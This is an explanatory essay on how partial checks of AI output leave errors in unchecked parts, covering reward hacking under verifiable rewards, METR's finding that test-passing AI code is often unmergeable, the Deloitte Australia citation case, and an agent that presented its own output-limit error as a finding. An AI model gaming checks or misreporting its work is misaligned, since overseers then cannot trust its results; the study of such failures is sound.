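# When humans verify only the checkable parts of AI output

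## What can and cannot be checked in an AI output

A *partial check* covers some of an output and leads to a decision about all of it. People who work with AI systems often make such checks, as when a manager opens two of the links in a report and forwards the whole thing, or a programmer runs the tests and accepts the code. Companies that train AI systems also do this when they compare a model's final answer with an answer key and reward the reasoning along with the answer. The *checkable part* of an output is the set of claims or properties that a given checker can test with the resources they are willing to spend. The *unchecked part* is everything else, including things that somebody could have checked but did not.

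### One briefing, sorted by what a check would take

Investment banks write stock-market briefings for clients. AI "deep research" tools, which search the web and write long reports with citations, now produce them too. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared briefings from four of these tools with the work of professional analysts. A briefing contains figures from a company's accounts, citations, an explanation of what drives the business, an earnings forecast and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. The claims below are invented examples of the types found in such briefings.

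| Type of claim | Example | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Revenue rose 8% last year. | A few minutes with the published accounts |
| Citation | A regulator opened an inquiry in March (with a link). | Opening the link and reading the page |
| Causal explanation | Revenue rose because the company cut its prices. | Sales data, and an analyst who can estimate sales at the old prices |
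| Forecast | Earnings per share will reach $4 next year. | A year's wait; until then, only a judgement of the assumptions |
| Recommendation | Buy. | Later share prices, plus a view of what the investor wants |

The effort that Haque and colleagues spent on scoring follows the same slope. For the citations they used AI models, which pulled 19 to 27 claims out of the average report, about four fifths of them numeric, and compared each with its source. The cited pages supported 86% of the claims from OpenAI's tool and 53% of those from Grok's. For another 3% to 13%, depending on the tool, the links were too generic, changeable or inaccessible to settle the matter. (The tools date from 2025, so the rates say little about current ones.)

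Haque and colleagues could check the recommendations only once share prices were known three and six months later, and they did not score "hold" because it predicts no direction. Even then, the outcome was a noisy guide. Google's Gemini had the best record at three months, with 73% of its buy and sell calls right about direction, but OpenAI's tool led at six months with 77%. Judging the assumptions and depth of analysis took human graders tens of hours per report, so the researchers gave most of that work to an AI judge, whose verdicts matched those of human experts on 80% of paired comparisons.

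The statements people submit to fact-checkers show a similar ordering. In *What do people want to fact-check?*, Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026) used a single language model to sort 2,473 statements that 457 people had submitted to an AI fact-checking system. Public records or direct observation could settle 85% of the statistical claims. Causal claims most often (47%) needed expert interpretation or modelling. No evidence could settle 63% of the normative claims, which say what is good or what ought to happen. No human checked the model's labels, so the percentages are rough, but the order is hard to doubt.

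### Four reasons why a claim goes unchecked

Sometimes checking takes too much time or money. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that a single claim in a technical AI report can take hours to verify and that a report may contain hundreds of claims. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), a test of long analytical answers by AI, calls manual verification at that scale "prohibitively expensive". Automated checking is cheaper, but more thorough checks still cost more. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method that breaks a mathematical proof into blocks and checks each one. Running it eight times on each of 200 proofs cost $264, while asking the same model to grade each proof directly eight times cost $30.

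Checking other claims takes expertise that the reader lacks. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a 237-page report, partly written with AI, that cited works which do not exist. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) recounts how Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law, caught the problem. Deloitte's report credited a law professor at Rudge's own university with a book that Rudge had never heard of, on a subject outside the professor's field. Anyone could have looked up the title in a minute, but it took a specialist to know which title to look up.

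A third obstacle is that the evidence may be out of reach, as with private facts, or may not exist yet, as with forecasts. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) worked with the British charity Full Fact to classify types of claims, and they treated personal experience as uncheckable. "I can't save for a deposit" may well be true, but no public source will confirm it. Evidence can also be hard to find for obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that AI models had written from memory. As the subjects grew more obscure, the share of claims that the auditors could confirm fell from 94% to 56%. The share they found false stayed under 2%, and the unverifiable share rose to make up the difference. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model does not assert more falsehoods on obscure subjects, but the audit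 doesn't establish this because nobody knows how many of the unverifiable claims are false. An earlier paper from the same project, *LLMpedia* (2026), is more careful, noting that a claim unverifiable today may become verifiable, or refutable, later.

Finally, a claim can be too vague to be proved wrong. "The company is well placed to benefit from industry trends" is compatible with almost any future. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a standard test, under which a verifiable claim must be specific, unambiguous and objective. "If interest rates fall, sales will rise" passes because it states its condition, while a hypothetical without a stated condition does not. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, measures factuality as the share of *verifiable* claims that are true, so a vague sentence cannot lower that score. *DEER* also scores whether a report contains enough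 reliable claims, which limits the benefit of vagueness.

A claim can be hard to check for several reasons at once. Checking the causal explanation in the briefing, for example, may take private sales data and a month of an economist's time. These reasons are still worth distinguishing, because a larger budget helps only with cost. A forecast can't be checked until enough time has passed, and a vague sentence must be rewritten before anyone can check it.

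### The boundary moves with the checker

Whether a claim can be checked depends on who is checking it, what tools they have, and how much time they have. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims from AI reports in their own fields, and hid among them some claims whose status the researchers already knew. Working without AI assistance, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They would have done better by rejecting every hidden claim, since four in five contained a planted error. The researchers then had AI agents dispute the existing verdicts and supply evidence, and the specialists ruled on each dispute. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had reached 90.9%. The specialists brought the same knowledge to both tasks, but in the second, the AI agents had gathered the evidence and argued the case.

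Preparation also affects what can be checked. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking a proposed answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial for anyone who has the answer key. Similarly, a good set of test cases makes it easy to check code that would be tedious to read. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, but can then use them to check any number of answers.

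Two checkers with the same evidence can also disagree. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic checkers over 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One found no support for 28.8% of the claims, the other for 11.0%. Both rejected 8.7%, and at least one rejected 31.1%. We cannot work out the true rate of unsupported claims from these figures, and a company that ran only one of the checkers would not know about the disagreement.

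### Why most checks are partial

AI has made output cheap to produce but mostly not cheap to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic model on this difference. In the model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. The gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to verify therefore widens, and at some point it becomes profitable for a firm to deploy unverified work, even though others may bear the damage. The paper also suggests that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread because users can judge them in seconds.

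This theoretical model treats human time as the bottleneck, but measurements suggest that the gap does not close when machines do the checking. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI models write misleading news articles and an AI agent fact-check them; the checking cost 3 to 169 times as much as the writing. Those articles were meant to deceive, so the ratio for an honest briefing could be lower. In ordinary programming, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that checking every step of an AI coding agent's work made a run cost 2.1 to 3.9 times as much as one without checks. Having AI do the checking is also risky because two systems that share the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors and create a false sense of confidence, as Catalini told Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*.

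Some outputs are easier to check than to produce. Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Fact-checking an essay, however, can take longer than writing it, and a briefing is much more like an essay than a sudoku. Each reader who wants to verify a briefing also has to do so separately. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that a scientific paper's author structures the argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

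So people limit how much they check, and they tend to check narrow facts. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, makes such limits explicit. Its instructions allow an AI judge at most one narrow outside fact-check per scoring criterion and forbid outside checks of recommendations and openly hypothetical assumptions. Under these instructions, a narrow check "does not certify the whole report".

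Deloitte replaced the faulty references and amended its summary of a court case. In the update note, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the firm said that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". That may be true, but replacing a false reference does not test the advice it was meant to support.

### How a check becomes a training signal

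People check an AI output to decide whether to accept it, but when a check is used in training, it also shapes the model's later outputs. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model produce answers, give each answer a score called a reward, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Variants of the method differ mainly in where the score comes from.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) derives its training signal from people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements of which answers are better, and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Last, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert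 calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". A *proxy reward* is a score that training uses in place of the quality that the developers want. This score can easily differ from that quality, because a rater who cannot tell whether the briefing's causal explanation is right still has to prefer one briefing to another, and may judge by how convincing it sounds.

*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A *verifier* is the program, model or person that decides whether a checked item passes. In RLVR, the verifier compares the final answer with a reference or runs the generated code against tests, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, attributes the method's appeal to a reward that takes little compute, needs no human annotation, and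 has a reputation for being hard to game.

Few of the briefing's claims can be checked against a known answer. For work like that, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, scores one by one. The criteria for the briefing might be that the revenue figure is right, the forecast states its assumptions and the risks section covers competitors. Each criterion has a weight, and the weighted scores combine into one reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that RLVR is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. With a rubric, more of the output gets some kind of check, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that the reward then depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

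Many developers turn these rewards into updates with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the verifier scores each. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing answer about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Because the calculation uses only the verifier's scores, an answer that passed with faulty reasoning gets the same +1.7 as one that passed with sound reasoning.

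That allows *reward hacking*, in which a model raises the proxy reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which the model should work out a general rule, but the checker tests only how the answer labels the given examples. After RLVR, models skipped the rule and listed the labels one by one. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

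A verifier's *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts as right. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, one language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured the rate for two small models. Between 9% and 18% of the wrong programs passed the example tests published with programming problems. When the models checked mathematical solutions for errors themselves, they accepted about 90% of the wrong ones.

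Most outputs that pass a test can be wrong even when the test has a low false positive rate. On one collection of programming problems, only 12% of the smaller model's wrong programs passed the tests, yet 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong. No correct program failed, so these figures imply that only about 6 in every 100 programs were correct. All 6 passed, along with about 11 of the 94 wrong ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that such checks can prove that an output is wrong but not that it is right.

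An output that has passed a partial check therefore raises three questions. The first is where its *residual errors* are, meaning the errors that remain after checking and correction. The second is whether partial checking only removes errors from the checked part and leaves those in the unchecked part (a composition effect), or also adds errors, because people choose outputs that pass (a selection effect) or because the producer changes what it makes (an adaptation effect). The third is how much more a reader trusts the briefing's forecast after looking up its revenue figure and finding it correct.

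## What checking some claims shows about the rest

Suppose an AI tool writes a report with 200 factual claims. A reader can check 120 of them and has no practical way to check the other 80. The tool gets 5% wrong in each group, which makes 6 errors among the checkable claims and 4 among the rest.

If the reader finds and corrects all 6 errors in the checked part, the 4 that remain are all in the unchecked part. The unchecked part's share of the errors rises from 40% to 100%, although nothing in it has changed. This is the *composition effect*. It does no harm in itself, since only 2% of the report's claims are now wrong, down from 5%. But a reader who has just checked 120 claims and corrected the errors may expect the other 80 to be just as accurate, when 5% of them are still wrong.

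The *selection effect* can arise when the reader asks for several drafts and keeps the one with the fewest checkable errors. If there are five drafts and errors fall at random, the chosen draft will average about 3.4 checkable errors instead of 6, but still 4 uncheckable ones, because the choice used no information about them. The outcome is worse if drafts with fewer checkable errors have more uncheckable ones. One draft might have 2 checkable errors and 9 uncheckable ones, perhaps because the tool looked up every figure and guessed at the explanations. A reader who compares it with the original finds 2 errors against 6, chooses it, corrects the 2, and is left with 9 errors instead of 4. Selection can also help if some drafts are more accurate throughout, because the one with the fewest checkable errors will then tend to have fewer uncheckable ones too.

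In the *adaptation effect*, the producer changes what it makes. Suppose the tool's developer rewards it for reports in which readers find few errors, and it learns to write 80 checkable claims and 120 uncheckable ones, with 10% of the uncheckable ones wrong. After the reader corrects every checkable error, 12 errors remain, more than the original report had before checking. Neither change alone would produce that many. Moving to 120 uncheckable claims at the old error rate would leave 6 errors, and doubling the error rate on the original 80 would leave 8.

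| Report | Errors the check finds | Errors left after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 6 | 4 |
| Best of five drafts, errors at random | 3.4 on average | 4 on average |
| Draft that trades one kind of error for the other | 2 | 9 |
| Report from a producer that has adapted | 4 | 12 |

The reader sees only the middle column, where the two reports that end up worst both look better than the original draft.

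### What a clean sample proves

A checker learns the most about the unchecked claims by choosing at random which claims to check. A *spot check* is a full check of a randomly chosen sample. If a share *p* of all claims is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* checks with no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Sixty such checks give a bound of about 5%, and 300 give a bound of about 1%.

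Now suppose the reader drew all 60 claims from the 120 checkable ones. The 5% bound then covers only those 120, so at most 6 of them are wrong. The checks have not touched the other 80, and in the worst case every one of those is wrong too. That makes 86 errors in 200 claims, or 43%. (Both bounds treat the sample as small compared with the report. Exact counting lowers them to 4% and 42%.)

Checking more of the checkable claims barely helps. If the reader checks the remaining 60 and finds them all correct, the 80 uncheckable claims could still all be wrong, which would be 40% of the 200. Nobody seriously expects that, but any lower estimate has to come from something other than the check, such as experience with similar reports. Random checks can also deter carelessness, because a producer can't tell which claims somebody will check, but that benefit is separate from what the sample proves.

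### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure how well a test works. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) helps doctors find prostate cancer, but it takes a biopsy to establish whether a man has the disease. Doctors recommend a biopsy only when a man's PSA is above some threshold. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that researchers therefore have little information about the men below it. The resulting distortion is called *verification bias*.

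An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Of 1,000 men, 100 have cancer. The test flags 200 men, 60 with cancer and 140 without, so it misses 40 cancers. Doctors biopsy all 200 flagged men but only 80 of the other 800, and they find 4 cancers among those 80. A researcher who counts only the men with biopsies concludes that the test caught 60 of 64 cancers, or 94%, when it actually caught 60 of 100. The same count makes the test look worse than it is at clearing healthy men. It cleared 76 of the 216 who had biopsies, or 35%, but 760 of all 900, or 84%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same two distortions in studies where only patients who test positive get the definitive test.

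Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that researchers still use. It estimates how many unverified patients have the disease from the disease rate among verified patients with the same test result. In the example, 4 cancers in 80 men become 40 in 800, which brings the estimate back to 60%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to several tests at once.

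The correction works only if the 80 men are typical of the 800. If their doctors ordered biopsies because of other symptoms, 4 in 80 is too high a rate for the rest. The correction also needs enough missed cases to be reliable. If the 80 men had by chance included 2 cancers instead of 4, the corrected figure would have been 75%, and with 6 it would have been 50%. If nobody below the threshold has a biopsy, the test appears to catch every cancer, and there are no biopsy results from which to estimate how many it missed.

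Researchers have often failed to notice verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

A company that investigates only the claims its automatic checker flags has the same problem as the doctors. Nearly every error it knows about will be one the checker caught, no matter how many the checker missed.

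Researchers sometimes use a different check for the cases they can't fully verify. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive test, and the researchers used another standard for the other 74. Using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate, both at detecting disease and at ruling it out. Readers of AI reports also mix standards when they compare the figures with published accounts but judge the explanations by whether they sound right.

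### Bounds, weights and claims that nobody can check

Around 1990 the economist Charles Manski began to work out what researchers can conclude from incomplete data before they assume anything about the missing part. For a partly checked report, the starting point is a weighted average:

overall error rate = (share checked × error rate in the checked part) + (share unchecked × error rate in the unchecked part)

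The error rate among the unchecked claims is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the range of possible overall error rates is as wide as the unchecked share. For the 200-claim report before correction, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 3% (only the 6 known errors) to 43% (those 6 and all 80 unchecked claims).

The same arithmetic applies to the encyclopedia audit in *LLMPEDIA*. The auditors could confirm only 56% of the claims on the most obscure subjects, so as many as 44% of those claims could be false.

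Applying assumptions separately shows how much each one narrows the range. If we assume that the 80 unchecked claims are wrong at most twice as often as the checkable ones, the top of the range drops from 43% to 7%. If we assume that they are wrong at least as often, the bottom rises from 3% to 5%. Both assumptions together give a range of 5% to 7%, which looks like a measurement, but without them the range is still 3% to 43%.

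When claims go unchecked only because checking them takes too much work, it is better to check a random sample of them than to skip them all. Suppose the checkers verify every easy-to-check claim and a random tenth of the hard ones. They then count each hard claim they verified ten times in the total, because it stands for ten like it. The resulting estimate is correct on average, even if the hard claims differ from the easy ones.

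*Prediction-powered inference*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, combines such a sample with a model's predictions, which can make the estimate more precise. Suppose an AI judge marks 8% of 2,000 claims as wrong. Experts then check a random 200 of those claims and find that 11% are wrong, while the judge had marked only 7% of the same 200. The judge was 4 percentage points too low on the sample, so the estimate for all 2,000 claims is 8% plus 4, or 12%. The method is valid even if the judge is poor, but the margin of error is then wider.

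Both methods require that every claim had some chance of a real check. A statement about a chief executive's private motives has no such chance, and giving other claims more weight can't make them represent it. The AI judge will still give a verdict on the statement, but experts can't tell whether that verdict is right, so any correction has to come from other kinds of claims. If the judge accepts false claims about motives more often than false claims about revenue figures, the experts can't detect this from the sample. For claims that can't be checked, the remaining options are Manski's bounds or an argument that errors in these claims are connected to errors in the checkable ones.

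### When one error is evidence about others

Checked claims are evidence about unchecked ones only if a shared cause affects the accuracy of both. Suppose that half of all AI reports come from a careful process that gets 2% of claims wrong, and half from a careless one that gets 10% wrong, and that these rates apply to every kind of claim. Before any check, the expected error rate in the unchecked part is 6%. A reader then checks 20 of the checkable claims at random. If all 20 are right, the report probably came from the careful process, and the expected error rate in the unchecked part falls to about 3%. If 2 are wrong, the report much more likely came from the careless process, and the expected rate rises to nearly 9%.

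This inference can fail in two ways. Errors in the checkable part may have a cause of their own, such as a faulty program that formats footnotes, in which case they are no evidence about the explanations and forecasts, which never went through that program. Alternatively, somebody may have corrected the checkable part before the reader saw it. That improves the report, but both kinds of report then pass all 20 checks, so passing them leaves the expected error rate in the unchecked part at 6%.

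Shared causes can also disappear over time. Fahn and Li argue that length, polish and coherence used to be imperfect but informative signs of effort, so readers could often spot weak work from its appearance. AI tools now produce polished documents with almost no effort, so polish no longer shows that anyone worked on the substance. Correct citations may become less informative in the same way. If a tool looks up every reference automatically, a perfect reference list is evidence that the tool works but provides little evidence about the quality of the analysis.

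### The Deloitte Australia report

In the Deloitte case, the Australian government had to decide what invented references implied about the rest of a report. In the report, Deloitte reviewed whether the IT system that automates penalties under the Targeted Compliance Framework followed the law and the government's own policy. The framework penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their welfare payments.

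A partial check took place three days before the final version. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "initial formatting issues". Nine were about broken links and three were about page numbers. None were about whether the cited works existed or supported the text.

On 22 August 2025, the department received a journalist's questions about four of the cited works. Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". It also drafted a press statement saying that the content of each article it had referenced was accurate, although some of those works did not exist. Within a week, the journalist asked about an error in the body of the report, where Deloitte had quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

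The corrected version came out in October. Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, rewrote the reference list, removed the invented quotation and fixed typing errors. It also disclosed that it had used an AI model. The recommendations and main findings did not change. The findings included poor documentation, undetected defects in the system, and a punitive approach that worsened the effects of those defects. A spokesman for the department said that "the substance of the independent review is retained".

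Deloitte's own account suggests that the false references did not share a cause with any errors in the analysis. In a letter that the Department of Finance released, the firm said that after the review was finished, its staff had used AI for two publishing tasks, shortening a summary of the court case and completing and formatting the citations. If the errors arose only in those tasks, we can infer little from them about the findings, which came earlier.

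Other evidence points to a broader cause, inadequate review. According to the same letter, Deloitte also used an AI tool, with the department's consent, to analyse the computer code at the centre of the review. Staff checked the output of both this tool and the one used for the citations, but Deloitte conceded that they had not caught every error. In a later apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A weak review could have missed errors in the code analysis as easily as in the footnotes.

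The corrected version contained new citation errors, according to Karp's *Deloitte AI Scandal* (2025). HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reported that the department had confirmed Deloitte did the citations for this version by hand, so the AI formatting step can't explain all of the citation errors. This is still indirect evidence about the analysis, because nobody has published an error found in the code review itself.

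The replacements for the false references raise a different doubt, about whether the original claims were based on particular sources. On the day of the journalist's questions, Deloitte sent the department a list of corrections. The original report had cited one nonexistent book six times, with page numbers. Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same chapter from a real book, without page numbers. Chris Rudge, the academic who had found the errors, noticed that the published correction sometimes replaced one false reference with five or more real ones. He told The Guardian that this suggested the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source" (*Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, 2025). Two academics cited in the new version also told Karp that they doubted their work was relevant.

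These objections concern whether a source supports a claim, which is harder to check than whether the source exists. The department's own check mostly tested whether the references existed. Staff marked each one as "accurate" or "review required". They marked citations of Deloitte's interview records as accurate, noting that the records were "held on file and not publicly available". In another case, the journalist had pointed out that a real article, which Deloitte had cited under a false title, argued against a position close to the one it was meant to support. Deloitte corrected the title, called the supposed conflict "largely academic", and kept the citation.

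Rudge has taken two positions on the report that are both reasonable, though they seem to conflict. He told Tadros and Karp that readers could not trust the recommendations because an AI had done the core analysis, but he told The Guardian that he hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because its conclusions agreed with other widespread evidence. The errors make the report weaker evidence for its findings, but they do not make the findings false, and some of the findings have support elsewhere. Austaxpolicy noted, for example, that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had separately found that cancellations of income support under the framework were unlawful. Such evidence gives less support to the recommendations for rebuilding the system, because showing that the system is broken does not establish how to fix it.

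Officials took the errors as evidence about more than the footnotes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations wrote to Deloitte in September that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations", according to correspondence the department released. It asked for the final payment back, about A$98,000 of a A$440,000 fee, but kept the findings. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) recounts that in October the Department of Finance asked what Deloitte had done to ensure that similar problems did not "remain undetected elsewhere". The Department of Finance also wrote to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year.

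Fortune (2025) soon reported fabricated research in a second Deloitte report, written for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada. Two cases make a shared weakness more plausible, but they can't show how common it is. People investigated these reports because something in them looked wrong, much as doctors order biopsies for men with high PSA. To estimate the rate, someone would have to check a random sample of the firm's reports, including those nobody suspects.

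## Where errors remain in code, mathematics and cited text

In some fields, researchers can fully examine work that has already passed a routine check, whether or not anyone suspects an error. An experienced developer can read code that passed its tests and decide whether to accept it. After a computer has confirmed every step of a proof, a mathematician can check whether the theorem is the intended one. Opening a link shows that a cited source exists, and someone with more time can find out whether it supports the claim.

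### Code that passes its tests

To change a shared software project, a programmer submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed edits. The project's *maintainers* read it and decide whether to merge it into the main code. Benchmarks for AI coding agents usually replace the maintainers with automated tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests do not measure whether the code is readable, documented or consistent with the rest of the project.

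METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared whether AI-written code passes tests with whether it is fit to merge. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent did not see the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions, and 38% of its attempts passed them. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the researchers estimated that these four still needed 26 minutes of human work on average.

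| Problem found in the review | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Runs that passed the tests were much more likely to have a working core function, which is what the tests measure. Other problems were about as common in the passing runs as in the failing ones. This fits a composition effect, in which keeping only passing code removes one type of error and leaves the rest at their old rate. But only four runs passed, so one run shifts each rate among them by 25 points, and a moderate selection effect in either direction remains possible. The two projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and formatting,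 and a small company might have accepted some of the rejected code.

The 2025 study did not measure how strict its reviewers were. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) did, by giving active maintainers a mixture of human and AI work without telling them which was which. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, and 265 of these pull requests had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human pull requests that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. A rejection therefore does not always indicate an error, because maintainers disagree with each other and with their predecessors.

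To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its work accepted scored 50%. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

Some of the rejections were about style, but others were about code that broke something else in the project or did not fix the reported problem. The tests were supposed to catch code that did not fix the problem, but they cover only some inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs. Much of a program's behaviour therefore goes unchecked, along with its style and documentation.

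Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but equally valid solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 pull requests, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found valid work on only one issue.

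If developers were training models to pass tests at the expense of everything else, the gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions should widen with newer models. METR estimated that it widened by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. For only the models that were the best available when released, the estimate was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. Comparisons between individual models are also mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more cases in which its passing code did not do the job, perhaps only because more of its code had passed. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. To detect an adaptation effect, researchers have to vary the reward, for example by training models on simple unit tests.

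The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and each model had only one attempt. A programmer overseeing a coding agent would normally ask it to fix what the maintainers objected to. The rejection rates therefore show the risk of accepting code because it passed the tests, not the limit of what the agents could produce.

### Models that tie on benchmarks

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

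*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the project, in which GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models. Astra set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A routine check would probably have missed this error, because recounting the runs would have confirmed the 22% without showing that the explanation was wrong.

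Hand grading does not always find a problem. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

The 17-point difference shows that two models can look equal on benchmarks and still differ considerably in work that benchmarks leave out. One possible cause is an adaptation effect, since Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Another is that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and the two models may differ in the other skills that Epoch's work requires. The result comes from one organisation's tasks and graders, so another employer might find a different gap.

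### Right answers from wrong steps

In mathematics, the easiest check is to compare the final answer with an answer key, but a solution with faulty reasoning can pass it. For example, if a box holds two rows of two eggs, adding the number of rows to the number of eggs in each row gives 4, the same as multiplying them, but only multiplying would work for three rows of five.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often language models reach right answers through faulty reasoning. They trained models on school word problems with feedback on either the final answer alone or each step. Both methods produced similar shares of right answers, but getting the steps right as well required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that had learned to imitate it. Among solutions with right answers, the share with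 faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% in the best earlier results to 3.4% in theirs.

The experiment shows that training can improve the unchecked steps without changing the checked answers much. It does not show that training on answers makes the steps worse, because a model might already reason badly before training and fail to improve. The models were much less capable than today's, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

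### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

AI systems now write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and a proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of the proof. The kernel rejects a proof with a wrong step even if the theorem is true. It cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

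The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A two-line Lean version looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but nobody can prove it, so the first person to try would find the mistake.

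A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally required n to be a multiple of 4. Fermat proved that case, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The file would contain a correct proof of a much weaker theorem than its title suggests.

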